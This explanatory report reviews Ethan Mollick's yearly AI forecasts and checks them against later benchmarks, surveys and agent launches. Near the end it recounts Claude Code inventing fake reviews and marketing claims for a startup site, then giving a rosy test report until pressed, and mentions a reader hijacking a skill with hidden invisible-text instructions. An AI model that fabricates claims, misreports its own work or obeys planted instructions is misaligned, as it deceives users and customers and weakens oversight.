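# Ethan Mollick's new-year AI outlooks: "Signs and Portents", "Prophecies of the Flood" and how their forecasts held up

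## What are these new-year posts, and what did "Signs and Portents" expect of 2024?

Ethan Mollick is a management professor at the Wharton School of the University of Pennsylvania, where he studies innovation and entrepreneurship. He started his newsletter, One Useful Thing, in November 2022, planning to write about a different management paper in each post. OpenAI released ChatGPT that same month, and the newsletter soon turned to what AI systems can do and how people use them in offices and classrooms. Mollick tries the systems himself, reports on academic studies of them (some of them his own) and gives practical advice. His second book on the subject, *Co-Existence*, came out in October 2026, two and a half years after his first, *Co-Intelligence*.

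Each January from 2024 to 2026, Mollick also wrote about where AI was heading. Readers, not Mollick, group the three posts as an "annual outlook", and the posts are not much alike. "Signs and Portents", published in One Useful Thing on 6 January 2024, surveys the year ahead. In "Prophecies of the Flood", a year later, he mostly weighs other people's forecasts, above all claims from inside the AI companies that artificial general intelligence (AGI) was near. Definitions of AGI vary, but here it means AI that matches or beats human experts at most intellectual tasks. The January 2026 post describes a trial of a coding agent, an AI system that takes a goal and carries out many steps toward it by itself, and ends with a forecast. Only the 2024 post comes close to a list of predictions, and even there the reader has to pick them out of the prose.

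### Looking for the future where it has already arrived

Mollick concedes at the start of *Signs and Portents* that nobody can forecast AI accurately, so instead of speculating he looks for places where the future has already arrived. According to Amara's law, people overestimate a technology's effects in the short run and underestimate them in the long run. Mollick concludes from it that society changes more slowly than technology, and that nobody should expect huge effects across the whole world at once. He also cites the novelist William Gibson's remark that the future is already here but "unevenly distributed". Mollick takes this as advice to look at laboratories, small communities, and users with unusual needs, who often adapt a technology before its makers do.

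Mollick bases his forecasts on early examples. A study of a large freelancing platform had found that postings for work AI could do fell 21% after ChatGPT came out, and that postings for graphic design fell 17% after image generators arrived. Mollick expects similar effects across the rest of the economy, though he notes that economists in one survey still predicted net job growth. He also cites companies that had changed how they work. Eric Vaughan, who runs the software firm IgniteTech, made AI use compulsory in the summer of 2023, paid for everyone's ChatGPT subscription, and fired those who had not at least tried it by the end of the month. Another organisation made teams spend a couple of hours trying to automate a job before they could hire someone to do it. Most firms were doing nothing like this, but Mollick infers from the few exceptions that more leaders will follow.

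This is a sensible way to guess the direction of change, but a poor way to guess when it will happen. The IgniteTech example shows what a determined chief executive can do, but not how many others will follow within twelve months. Amara's law allows for slow change and Gibson's remark for fast change, so together they fit almost any year and don't help with timing either.

Mollick's best evidence is a trial he helped run at Boston Consulting Group, a large management consultancy, and reported in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2023). In the spring of 2023, 758 consultants took part, about 7% of the firm's consultants at individual-contributor level. Each first did a baseline task without AI. The researchers then randomly assigned them to one of three conditions: no AI, access to GPT-4 (OpenAI's best model at the time), or GPT-4 plus some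 training in how to prompt it. About half of the consultants (385) worked on ideas for new products, a set of 18 tasks that GPT-4 could handle. In this group, those with AI finished 12.2% more tasks on average, finished them 25.1% faster, and produced work more than 40% better in quality than the control group's. Consultants who had scored below average at baseline improved by 43%, and those who had scored above average improved by 17%.

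Mollick gives the three headline numbers in his post. He does not give the result from the other 373 consultants, who had to solve a business problem using company figures and interviews. The researchers had chosen that problem to be beyond GPT-4's abilities, and consultants with AI were 19 percentage points less likely to get it right than those without. Dell'Acqua and colleagues coined the term "jagged technological frontier" for this unevenness: AI does well at some tasks that look hard and badly at others that look no harder, and the user cannot tell in advance which is which. Mollick's post does include this idea, and he advises that people can find the frontier only by using the tools.

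Both results depend on which tasks the researchers picked. The trial is good evidence that a publicly available model could raise or lower the quality of skilled work by a lot. But a forecast about jobs would require knowing how much of a consultant's week goes to tasks on each side of the frontier, which the trial was not designed to measure.

Mollick is also a little quick to generalise from such studies. He calls it a universal result that AI helps weak performers most, though he adds that this may be temporary. Later in the same post, he describes a six-month experiment in which GPT-4 advised small-business owners in Kenya. The best owners improved by 20%, but the weakest did worse than they would have without it, partly because they asked questions the AI was bad at answering.

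### The survey of AI researchers

The post opens with a survey of almost 3,000 published AI researchers, which Mollick offers as proof that AI was moving much faster than even experts had expected. He reports that their average estimate of when AI could beat humans at every possible task had moved from 2060 to 2047 in a single year, and that they saw a 10% chance of it by 2027.

The figures are right, but the wording is imprecise. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers in autumn 2023, and 1,714 of them received the question behind the 2047 figure. The question was about "high-level machine intelligence", defined as the point when unaided machines can do "every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Respondents were told to consider feasibility rather than adoption, to ignore tasks where being human is an advantage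 in itself (such as sitting on a jury), and to assume that science continues without major disruption. This definition sets a much higher bar than the usual one for AGI because it also includes physical work and cost. Someone could therefore consistently expect AGI in 2030 and high-level machine intelligence in 2047.

Nor is 2047 an average of dates. Each researcher gave three pairs of a year and a probability. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve F_i(t) to each person's answers, giving that person's probability that the milestone arrives by year t, and then took the mean of all n curves:

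F(t) = (F_1(t) + F_2(t) + … + F_n(t)) / n

F(t) reaches 50% in 2047. This is different from the average of the dates researchers gave, which matters because their opinions ranged so widely. A researcher who expects the milestone in the year 3000 would move the average date far into the future, but can lower the mean curve by at most 1/n.

Small changes in wording greatly changed the answers. Half the respondents named the years by which they would give the milestone a 10%, 50% or 90% chance, and their 50% point came 17 years out. The other half gave probabilities for set years, and their 50% point came 34 years out. The researchers do not know which wording is more accurate, so they weighted the two equally. A separate group of 774 was asked when machines could do every *occupation* better and more cheaply, and their 50% date was 2116. Grace and colleagues admit that they cannot explain the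 gap of some 70 years between two questions that mean nearly the same thing. Mollick mentions none of this, so his post makes the experts' view seem much firmer than it was.

The 13-year shift is more reliable than the date, because both surveys asked the question in the same ways. But it supports Mollick's point less than it seems to, because the researchers surveyed had moved their forecasts for AI in general much earlier and those for specific tasks only slightly earlier. In the journal version of the paper, published in October 2025, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report that forecasts for 32 specific tasks moved only one year earlier on average between 2022 and 2023, with 21 moving earlier and 11 later. Of the 18 tasks they could compare with a 2016 survey, 15 had moved later. The researchers surveyed expected AI to do most of the tasks within ten years. The exceptions included proving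 theorems fit for a top mathematics journal (22 years) and solving a long-standing problem such as one of the Millennium Prize problems (27 years).

The survey's organisers repeated it in 2024, but AI Impacts' *FAQ* still listed the results as "coming soon" in October 2025, and a review from April 2026, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, still relied on the 2023 figure. According to the FAQ, 15% of the roughly 20,000 researchers invited in 2023 responded. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, from June 2026, reports a similar date from a different panel, whose median forecast for AGI is 2050. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, gives that panel's definition of AGI: AI must outdo the top tenth of experts at 90% of non-physical work, at no more than five times the human cost. Because the panel consisted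 of different people answering a different question, its 2050 forecast is not evidence that opinion has shifted back since 2023.

### Nine forecasts

*Signs and Portents* contains nine forecasts definite enough to list. "Dated" means Mollick ties the forecast to 2024, either explicitly or because the post is about the coming year.

| What Mollick expected | How sure he sounded | Type |
|---|---|---|
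| Companies will release models better than GPT-4 | "likely" | Dated |
| Google and Microsoft will build AI into their applications | "going to be" | Dated |
| More executives will see AI as transformational | "going to" | Dated |
| Effects like those on freelance work will spread through the economy | "likely" | Too vague to check: no date or size |
| AI will alter almost every area of information security, and realistic fakes will multiply, especially around elections | "going to be"; "certainly" | Dated |
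| AI in education will make a lot of progress | "I expect" | Too vague to check: a date, but no measure |
| No legal ruling will do much to stop AI | the opposite is "extremely unlikely" | Conditional on a ruling against an AI company |
| AI development will speed up for a while before it slows | "most likely" | Too vague to check: no date or measure |
| People will need 5 to 10 years to work out what GPT-4 can do | "I believe" | Conditional on AI development stopping |

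Several of these forecasts were safe bets. Microsoft already had a GPT-4 assistant in its Office programs, as Mollick says earlier in the post, and Google had announced a rival to GPT-4. His method is likely to produce safe bets because it finds things that have begun and predicts more of them. The forecast about executives is also easy to meet, since any increase would satisfy it.

Mollick's forecast about the courts was riskier, because a single sweeping judgment could have proved it wrong. The New York Times had just sued OpenAI for training on its articles, and some people hoped or feared that a ruling would halt the industry. Mollick did not expect this, for three reasons: companies such as Adobe already trained only on data they had clear rights to, openly released models could not be recalled, and laws differ between countries (Japan seemed to treat training as outside copyright).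 His forecast about GPT-4 can't be tested this way, because it describes a world in which AI development stopped in January 2024.

Mollick gives no probabilities for these forecasts, so they can't be given an accuracy score. The usual measure for yes-or-no forecasts is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. Mollick's score would depend on what probability a grader assigned to "likely". At 60%, he scores 0.16 if better models appear and 0.36 if they do not. At 95%, the scores are 0.0025 and about 0.90. Nine forecasts would also be far too few to tell whether the things he calls likely happen more often than not. Other people have made forecasts that can be scored. For instance, AI Digest ran a survey in which people forecast AI progress over 2025, and Epoch AI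 later helped to analyse how accurate they had been.

The remaining option is to judge each forecast in words. The investor Nathan Benaich already does this in his yearly State of AI Report, where he marks his own predictions from the year before. According to Lee, Benaich's latest tally was two right, five partly right and three wrong, and he marks a prediction with several conditions on all of them, not just the easiest.

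This report sorts Mollick's forecasts into four categories, including one for those with no clear test. A forecast *held* if what it describes happened, by the stated date if there was one. It *partly held* if only some of it happened, or if it happened late or in a much weaker form. It *failed* if the date passed without the event, or if the opposite happened. It is *not checkable* if it depended on a condition that was never met, or if fair readings of its wording give different answers. A vague forecast can still be judged if the evidence points the same way on every fair reading.

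### Should you wait?

Ten days after *Signs and Portents*, Mollick asked in *The Lazy Tyranny of the Wait Calculation* (One Useful Thing) what such expectations should mean for someone about to start a long project. A trip to Barnard's Star would take 12,000 years with today's rockets but perhaps fifty with a fusion drive, so later ships would overtake a crew that left now. In general, waiting is faster whenever the wait plus the time the job takes afterward is less than the time it would take if begun today. Mollick thought he had lost out this way himself, because he had spent years building teaching games and the tools to make them, and GPT-4 could then do much of the same from a prompt. For a novel or a piece of software in 2024, the calculation depends on how good AI will get and how fast. He expected AI to become "significantly better than GPT-4", with some chance of AGI, and to improve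 at about the pace of the past year. He took seriously the forecasts of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that AGI was coming soon, as well as a prediction market that put full AGI within a decade, but he noted that many researchers disagreed. He also warned against relying too heavily on the calculation, since people who wait learn nothing in the meantime and may never start, and progress may stall. A reader raised a deeper objection in the comments: unlike a starship, which cannot change its engine halfway, a project already under way can switch to a better model the day it comes out, and its team will understand the problem better than anyone who waited.

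## How did "Prophecies of the Flood" weigh the AI labs' claims about AGI?

In January 2024 Mollick treated Altman's forecasts of AGI as one opinion among several, but a year later such forecasts were his main subject. *Prophecies of the Flood* (Mollick, 2025) considers the claims of researchers inside the AI labs who had begun to speak of an imminent "flood of intelligence". Mollick defines AGI as AI that beats human experts at most intellectual tasks, and admits that this definition is imprecise.

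### What the insiders were saying

Mollick shows a sample of the researchers' statements as an image and quotes none of them in his text. In a prominent statement from early January, Altman (2025) wrote in *Reflections* that OpenAI was "confident we know how to build AGI as we have traditionally understood it" and was beginning to aim beyond it, at superintelligence. He added that in 2025 the first AI agents might "join the workforce" and "materially change the output of companies".

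Altman's claim is less definite than it sounds. He gives no date for AGI, and a company can know how to build something long before it builds it. He also doesn't explain how AGI has traditionally been understood, and definitions differed widely. The programmer Simon Willison, in *My AI/LLM predictions for the next 1, 3 and 6 years* (2025), mentions a press report that OpenAI and Microsoft were defining AGI as a system that can generate $100 billion in profit.

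Others went further than Altman. Vedant Misra, a researcher at Google DeepMind, wrote that only a few hundred people in the world understood what was coming, and that either they were all wrong or everything was about to change. Marketing AI Institute's *A Leading AI Expert Just Warned of an Incoming "Flood of Intelligence"* presents his remark alongside Mollick's post. The writer Gwern Branwen, who did not work at a lab, suggested that OpenAI's new models could produce training data for better models, which could then do the same.

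Rumours that OpenAI had secretly built AGI then spread so far that Altman denied them on 20 January. *Sam Altman tells AI fans to lower their expectations as rumors swirl* (Nolan, 2025) reports that he told his followers to cut their expectations "100x". Noam Brown, a leading OpenAI researcher, had complained a few days earlier about "vague AI hype". He saw good reasons for optimism but also "plenty of unsolved research problems". Nolan attributes a line about superintelligence in "a few thousand days" to Altman's January essay, but the essay does not contain it.

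### Reasons to doubt and reasons to listen

Mollick gives four reasons for doubt. Bold predictions help insiders raise money, push up valuations, and perhaps convince themselves of their own historical importance. Technologists have often made confident forecasts that turned out to be decades early. AI's abilities are still uneven, which Mollick calls a "jagged frontier", and he doesn't expect this to be easy to fix. Even if AGI came within a year or two, organisations, schools and working habits would change much more slowly, so most people might not notice.

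Unlike the other objections, slow adoption gives no reason to doubt that AGI is near. It only casts doubt on the insiders' other claim, that AGI will change society soon. The jagged frontier is a weaker objection than it looks, because Mollick's definition requires AI to beat experts at *most* intellectual tasks, so a system could meet it and still fail at some easy ones. Mollick came close to accepting this in April 2025, when he wrote that the newest models could credibly count as a "Jagged AGI" (quoted by Willison).

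The point about incentives is fair. Altman mentions in his essay the "crazy amount of capital" OpenAI turned out to need. But a motive to exaggerate doesn't make a claim false, and past forecasters' mistakes about other technologies are only weak evidence about this one.

Mollick weighs these doubts against the insiders' apparent sincerity and the public evidence that was starting to support their claims. He concedes that their certainty alone would not matter. People who have convinced themselves of their own importance are also sincere. Insiders see models before anyone else, but outsiders can't tell how much of their confidence comes from this early access. So the case for listening to them depends almost entirely on the public evidence.

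### The three o3 results

Most of that evidence concerned o3, a reasoning model OpenAI announced on 20 December 2024 and trained to work through a problem at length before answering. Almost nobody outside OpenAI had used it when Mollick wrote. He highlighted its results on three tests.

The Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A test (GPQA) has multiple-choice questions that are hard to answer even with a search engine. People with PhDs and internet access got 34% right outside their own specialty and 81% right within it, and o3 got 87%. The Marketing AI Institute's summary gives only the 34%, so it shows o3's 53-point lead over PhDs outside their specialty but omits its six-point lead over specialists. Mollick warns in a footnote that o3 might have trained on the questions, which were public, though he knew of no sign that it had. Multiple-choice questions also leave out much of an expert's job,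 since someone else has already framed the problem and listed the possible answers.

FrontierMath is a set of original problems that mathematicians wrote for the research group Epoch AI. A typical problem takes a specialist several hours, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026). No earlier model had solved more than 2% of the problems, and OpenAI reported 25% for o3. In a footnote, Mollick quotes the mathematician in charge, who said that 40% of o3's correct answers were in Tier 1 (the easiest), 50% in Tier 2 and 10% in Tier 3. Tier 3 successes made up about 2.5% of the whole test (0.25 × 0.10), and the mathematician thought most of them came from "heuristic shortcuts" rather than real understanding. Shortcuts can work because a program checks only the final answer, which is often a single number.

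Mollick calls FrontierMath's Tier 3 "genuine research-level problems". Epoch AI's later *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* says the hardest problems in Tiers 1 to 3 would suit an advanced graduate student, and only the added Tier 4 is research-level. Outsiders cannot judge the difficulty because most of the problems are secret. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* argues that a higher score might mean AI is doing deeper mathematics, or just that more of the problems turned out to be unexpectedly simple for it.

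OpenAI was also more involved in the test than most readers knew. After Mollick's post, Epoch AI explained in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* that OpenAI had commissioned and owned the 300 core problems and had access to their solutions. Epoch AI was still finalising a set of 50 whose solutions OpenAI would not receive. It had announced OpenAI's involvement around the time of the o3 launch, but had not made clear who owned the problems or could see the answers, and many of the contributing mathematicians had not known. OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the material, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. This is not evidence that OpenAI cheated, but in January nobody else could check the score it had announced.

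Epoch AI published its own test of o3 on 18 April 2025, just after the model's release, according to Crouse (2025) in *OpenAI's o3*. o3 scored about 10%, according to Gülen (2025) in *OpenAI's o3 claimed 25%, independent test says "try 10"*. This does not prove OpenAI's claim of 25% false, because the company had released a different version of o3, which it described as tuned for speed. An audit also found errors in 42% of the test's problems. Models scored higher across the board on the corrected version, which Epoch AI published in June 2026, so the early scores, including o3's, were probably a little low. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 87% on the corrected Tiers 1 to 3, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026).

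François Chollet designed ARC-AGI to measure how well a system adapts to tasks it has not seen before. Its puzzles require no expert knowledge. Each shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns one grid into the other and apply it to a new grid. OpenAI's previous reasoning model, o1, had scored at most 32%, and the best single system had scored 53%, according to Kowatek's *OpenAI's o3 shows remarkable progress on ARC-AGI, sparking debate on AI reasoning*. Combinations of systems had already passed 81%, as Chollet pointed out in Maginative's *OpenAI's o3 Sets New Record, Scoring 87.5% on ARC-AGI Benchmark*.

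The 87.5% that Mollick cites came from an extremely expensive run. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), o3 scored 75.7% within the public leaderboard's $10,000 limit, and the higher score took 172 times as much computing. The cheaper setting cost $6,677 for 400 practice puzzles, or about $17 each (Willison, *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB*, 2024). OpenAI did not disclose the price of the more expensive setting, but if cost rose in proportion to computing, it was nearly $2,900 a puzzle. Mollick's footnote mentions the expense but not the lower score.

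OpenAI had also trained o3 on the test's public training puzzles. The puzzles exist for that purpose, but the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell explains in *Did OpenAI Just Solve Abstract Reasoning?* that the test is meant for solvers that need little special training.

The version of o3 that OpenAI released did much worse. It scored 41% at its low setting and 53% at its medium one, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025). On a harder successor test, ARC-AGI-2, it scored no more than 3% at either setting. Chollet had guessed in December that o3 would score under 30% on that test and that a smart person would score over 95%. The top entry in the 2025 ARC-AGI-2 contest reached only 24%, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026).

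The ARC-AGI result was still the most independent of the three, because Chollet's organisation took part in the testing. Even the cheaper run more than doubled o1's best score, and ARC Prize called it a "surprising and important" jump. For the other two tests, Mollick relied on one lab's figures to judge the labs' claims. But he drew a modest conclusion from them, that AI may "quite quickly" break through barriers that had seemed impassable. The later corrections don't undermine that conclusion, because even at 10%, the released o3 scored five times as high on FrontierMath as the best model before the December announcement.

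### Deep Research and the question of general agents

Mollick's other main piece of evidence was Google's Deep Research, which he could check himself. It is a narrow agent, built only to search the web and write reports. He asked it to compare ways of funding high-growth startups from the founders' point of view. It drew up a plan, read 173 websites, and produced a 17-page paper with 118 references within a few minutes.

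Mollick was qualified to judge the report because he had taught Wharton's introductory entrepreneurship class for more than a decade, written a book on the subject and started companies. He found the report "pretty solid" and saw no obvious errors. It missed most scholarly work because it used only sources outside paywalls. He also thought it was a bit shallow and did not argue strongly where the evidence conflicted. He ranked it below the best human work but above many of the reports he sees.

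This is a single trial on a well-covered topic. Mollick spotted no errors on a read-through, but he doesn't say that he checked the 118 references, which would have been a stronger test. But Willison, who is more sceptical about agents in general, was also impressed. He asked Deep Research for large pelican roosts like the one near his home, and it found a survey that listed the ten biggest.

Mollick also learned from the project's leader that Deep Research was a pilot by a small team. He inferred that others with strong incentives could build narrow agents for their own fields, and concluded that such agents were now "a real product, rather than a future possibility".

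Mollick left open whether general agents, which could take on almost any task done on a computer, would soon follow. He wrote that Willison thought they would not, although Altman had argued otherwise. Willison predicted that in 2025 agents would "fail to happen, again", except for coding and research assistants, which already worked. By agents he meant assistants that go out into the world and act semi-autonomously on a user's behalf, for instance by booking a holiday. His main worry was that language models are gullible. An assistant with a credit card might buy from the first website that claimed to have the best bargains, and he did not expect any model in the next twelve months to be reliable enough.

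The two forecasts conflict less than Mollick implies. Altman wrote that agents "may" change what companies produce, and did not say they would be general. If coding agents had transformed software firms in 2025 while no one trusted an AI to book a flight, both forecasters could have claimed to be right. Mollick set a higher bar than Altman by asking whether general agents would work "reliably and safely". Willison wrote in January 2026 that he had done "very badly" on his predictions from the year before, but did not say there which ones were wrong.

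### Does the timeline matter?

Mollick ends by setting the labs' timeline aside. He worries most that people are "not adequately preparing" even for the AI they already have. He writes that AI researchers work on making systems behave well, but far fewer people describe what a world full of AI would be like. He thinks the labs should not decide that alone.

Whether this works depends on the preparation. Suppose a measure costs *c*, brings a benefit *b* with today's AI, and brings a further benefit *B* if AGI arrives soon, which has probability *p*. The measure is worth taking if

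b + pB > c

If *b* alone is greater than *c* and AGI would do the measure no harm, people don't need to settle *p*, and Mollick is right that they can act without agreeing on dates. *Put On Your Waders* (2025), a blog post by a writing teacher who uses Mollick's *Co-Intelligence* in class, gives a good example. Students at the teacher's university may find AI banned in one course and welcomed in the next, and the university has not defined what they should be able to do with AI before they graduate. It could start defining this whether AGI is two years away or fifty.

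The argument is weaker for measures that make sense only if AGI is coming. Phil Trammell and Anson Ho of Epoch AI have compared proposals for sharing out wealth after AGI, which differ mainly in how much direct control over capital citizens would get. Few people would restructure an economy because of Deep Research, so *b* is small and the case for these proposals depends almost entirely on *p*. *B* can also be negative. A long course in supervising today's AI tools may be a good investment if those tools last ten years but a poor one if AGI replaces them in two, so anyone choosing such a course needs a view on whether the labs are right.

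*Put On Your Waders* also lists obstacles that might hold AGI back, including the power grid, the limits of AI reasoning, chip technology, and a public backlash over lost jobs. These objections apply more to the labs' claims than to Mollick's. A shortage of electricity might delay AGI for years, but people would still have the tools they were already using. The teacher agrees with Mollick that preparation is inadequate.

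Stephen Arnold, in ArnoldIT's *AI Doom* (2025), doubts that preparing is possible. He writes that warnings attract clicks, but that the many books about the 2008 financial crisis had no real effect on regulators or banks, and he sees no reason to expect more from the United Nations or the great powers this time. Mollick partly answers this by addressing managers and employees, who can change how their own workplace uses AI without waiting for a treaty. But the only practical step he recommends is to try Deep Research for the next report. Otherwise he asks people to start "having these conversations", and Arnold's complaint is that such conversations rarely lead to anything.

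## Were the forecasts about capability, agents and AGI borne out?

### Models since GPT-4

Mollick's forecast that models better than GPT-4 would probably come out in 2024 came true within two months. On 4 March, Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus and reported that it beat GPT-4 on a range of tests, including GPQA, where it scored about 50% to GPT-4's 36%. Anthropic's comparison was with the original GPT-4 rather than OpenAI's improved Turbo version, but by the end of the month Claude 3 Opus had also narrowly passed GPT-4 Turbo on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers. OpenAI's GPT-4o followed in May, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June, and OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1-preview, in September. The forecast was fairly safe, since Mollick had noted in One Useful Thing that such models were already in development.

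His forecast about Google and Microsoft came true just as quickly. Microsoft began selling its Office assistant to individual subscribers in January 2024, and Google put its Gemini model into Gmail and Docs for paying customers in February.

Mollick also expected AI development to speed up for a while before it slowed, but he named no measure. The most useful measure since then is the time horizon, introduced by the evaluation organisation METR in March 2025. It is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that a model completes with a 50% success rate. The best models then managed about an hour. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) reports up to 27 hours. That growth over 20 months implies a doubling about every 4.2 months, and METR estimates the current pace at 3.6 months. In March 2025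 it had put the doubling time over the previous six years at about seven months, a pace that would have turned one hour into only about seven by November 2026. The comparison is rough because METR now uses new and harder tasks, most of which involve software, but the gap is wide enough to say that development did speed up. The slowdown has not come, and Mollick set no date for it.

Scores on knowledge tests rose just as steeply. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many disciplines, the best model in the exam's January 2025 paper, by Phan and colleagues, scored 8%. Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) that Claude Fable 5.2, its strongest generally available model, scored 74.2%. Some of the gain may come from tools, which Fable 5.2 could use and the earlier models could not.

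These results also bear out Mollick's conclusion from the o3 scores, that barriers to AI might fall "quite quickly". In *The Shape of the Thing*, from March 2026, he reports that the best models score 94% on GPQA. He gives specialists' score as about 70%, without explaining why his January 2025 post said 81%. The models' score is higher than either figure. He also cites GDPval, in which industry experts compare AI's work on complex tasks with that of experienced people. The latest models matched or beat top performers 82% of the time. He adds that all these tests have flaws.

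Mollick's remark that people would need 5 to 10 years to work out what GPT-4 could do can't be checked, because development never stopped. He made much the same claim about newer models at the end of 2025, when he told Knowledge at Wharton that ten years of disruption would still lie ahead if development stopped "today".

### The Olympiad forecast

In the same interview, Mollick used the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the best school-age mathematicians, to show how far AI had exceeded expectations. Models from Google and OpenAI reached gold-medal standard in July 2025. Mollick said that "about 2.5% of super forecasters", people with outstanding forecasting records, had thought this would happen by 2025.

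The figure is a probability, not a share of forecasters. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, superforecasters in a 2022 tournament gave the outcome a 2.3% probability, and experts in the relevant field gave it 8.6%. Mollick's version suggests that a few people expected the gold, but superforecasters as a group thought it very unlikely. A 2.3% forecast of something that happens gets a Brier score of (1 − 0.023)², or about 0.95, where 1 is the worst possible score.

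The forecasters underestimated AI progress on more than one question. Across four questions on AI benchmarks, including the Olympiad, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts in the field gave them 24.6%. Both groups expected far more progress than there was on green hydrogen and on capturing carbon dioxide from the air, so they were not pessimistic about all technology.

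The tournament offers some support for Mollick's method of spotting developments that have already begun and predicting more of the same. Across all 38 questions with known answers, individual forecasters failed to beat a simple algorithm that extended the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute warns that this was partly because many questions concerned things that change slowly.

### Did general agents arrive?

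In January 2025 Mollick expected others to build narrow agents, but he did not predict whether general agents would soon follow. His forecast about narrow agents held up. In December 2025 Willison named coding and search as the two areas where agents had broken through. Deep Research itself had already gone out of fashion, because ordinary chatbots could produce comparable results much faster.

Willison called his forecast that agents would not arrive in 2025 "half right". General agents, which he had originally defined as assistants that do whatever their users ask, had not appeared. But agents in a broader sense, models that complete work by using tools over many steps, had become extremely useful. He was arguably too hard on himself, since he had made exceptions for coding and research, the areas that took off.

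A month later, in *Claude Code and What Comes Next* (One Useful Thing, January 2026), Mollick reported a sudden leap. He had asked Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, for a startup that would make him $1,000 a month without any work from him. The agent asked him three multiple-choice questions and decided to sell packs of 500 prompts for $39. It then worked alone for 74 minutes, wrote hundreds of files, and gave him a single program that put a working sales website online.

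The site was full of what Mollick calls "very sketchy fake marketing claims" that he had not asked for, including invented reviews. When he told Claude Code to test the site as a customer would, its first report was fairly positive, and it flagged the fake reviews only after he asked for a more critical report. Mollick had said in 2025 that general agents would matter if they worked "reliably and safely", and an agent that invents reviews to sell a product does not meet that standard.

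Mollick removed the sales link, so nobody knows what the site would have earned. He strongly suspected it would have made the $1,000, which would take 26 sales a month. In the comments on One Useful Thing, one reader doubted that anyone without Mollick's following would make that much, and a commenter who appears to be Mollick conceded that it "certainly isn't a sure thing". Another reader pointed out that once people know Claude can write such a pack in minutes, they have little reason to pay $39 for it when a subscription costs $20 a month. The trial is good evidence that an agent could build and launch a product, but it hardly tested whether the agent could run a business.

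### How an agentic harness works

Mollick attributes the leap to models that correct more of their own mistakes and to the "agentic harness", the software that gives a model tools and ways of working. The harness mainly gets around the limit on how much text a model can hold at once, known as its context window. Claude Code's context window held 150,000 words or more, but every message, document and image takes up space, and a model can't finish a program if half the code no longer fits.

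Claude Code can work for hours because it writes notes when its context window fills up, recording what it has done and where it was. It then clears the window, and a fresh copy of the model reads the notes, looks over the files produced so far and carries on.

Skills also save space in the context window. A skill is a set of written instructions for one kind of job, such as building a spreadsheet, along with the tools the job needs. The model loads a skill only when it's needed, so the instructions don't take up space the rest of the time, and the user doesn't have to supply the right prompt at the right moment.

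The model can also start subagents, which are copies of itself or other models, each with its own context window and one part of the job. Several can work at once, and the main model can send easy work to cheaper, faster ones. Other companies can connect their products through a shared standard, the Model Context Protocol.

Almost none of this is specific to programming, and Mollick ended the post by forecasting that harnesses for other kinds of knowledge work would come "in the near future". The forecast came true within the year, though at first people did much of this other work with the coding tool itself. In *What it feels like to work with Mythos*, Mollick (2026) describes using Claude Code with the new Claude Fable 5 model in June to map travel times from various cities. The model sent out helpers to collect data on more than 2,200 flights, rail timetables and road speeds, and wrote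 the software while they worked. When Mollick told it to replace its estimates for remote places such as Greenland with real times, it set up groups of agents to check each other's research. He found this a little unnerving because the model made hundreds of small choices that he neither saw nor approved.

By autumn, agents had reached people who don't use programming tools. OpenAI launched its personal agents, called Dots, in September and opened them to subscribers paying $20 a month on 2 December, as Fortune reported in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*. Dots can browse the web, send email and buy things through accounts the user connects. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in October that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts for Meta's rival agent, Muse, in a month and a half, according to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart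 of AI strategy*.

These are the assistants that Willison said would not appear in 2025, so general agents arrived about 20 months after Mollick raised the question. It is less clear whether they are reliable and safe. Ten million accounts show that people want such an assistant, but they don't show how often it gets an errand right. Willison's worry about gullibility still applies. A reader of the January post reported hijacking one of Claude Code's skills by hiding an instruction in invisible text, and a similar attack on an agent with access to someone's email and money could do more harm.

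### "Almost" AGI

In January 2025, Mollick wrote in One Useful Thing that insiders were claiming AGI would arrive "in the next year or two", which means by January 2027. Two months before that deadline, Mollick (2026) wrote in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* that Anthropic's newest model had "almost" reached AGI.

However, Mollick had changed the definition of AGI. In 2025 it meant machines that outperform expert humans across most intellectual tasks. In November 2026 it meant AI that equals most human experts at the majority of intellectual work that people do on a computer. The new definition is easier to meet because AI only has to match experts, and work that involves other people or the physical world no longer counts. Mollick acknowledges that this excludes most actual jobs, in which using a computer is only one task among many.

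The second change can determine whether an AI counts as AGI. Suppose, for illustration, that 70% of intellectual tasks can be done on a computer, and an AI matches experts at 60% of those but only 10% of the rest. It matches them at most computer tasks but at only 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 45% of all intellectual tasks, so it would be AGI only if the definition were limited to computer tasks.

Mollick tried Fable 5.2 on very different jobs before its release. From one prompt, it made a short film entirely in code, which he thought was as good as a human expert's. It also turned a tiny USB keyboard into a games console on the first try, although he could find no public instructions for this. It had to read the code of the two programs that control the keyboard, and it then wrote six games.

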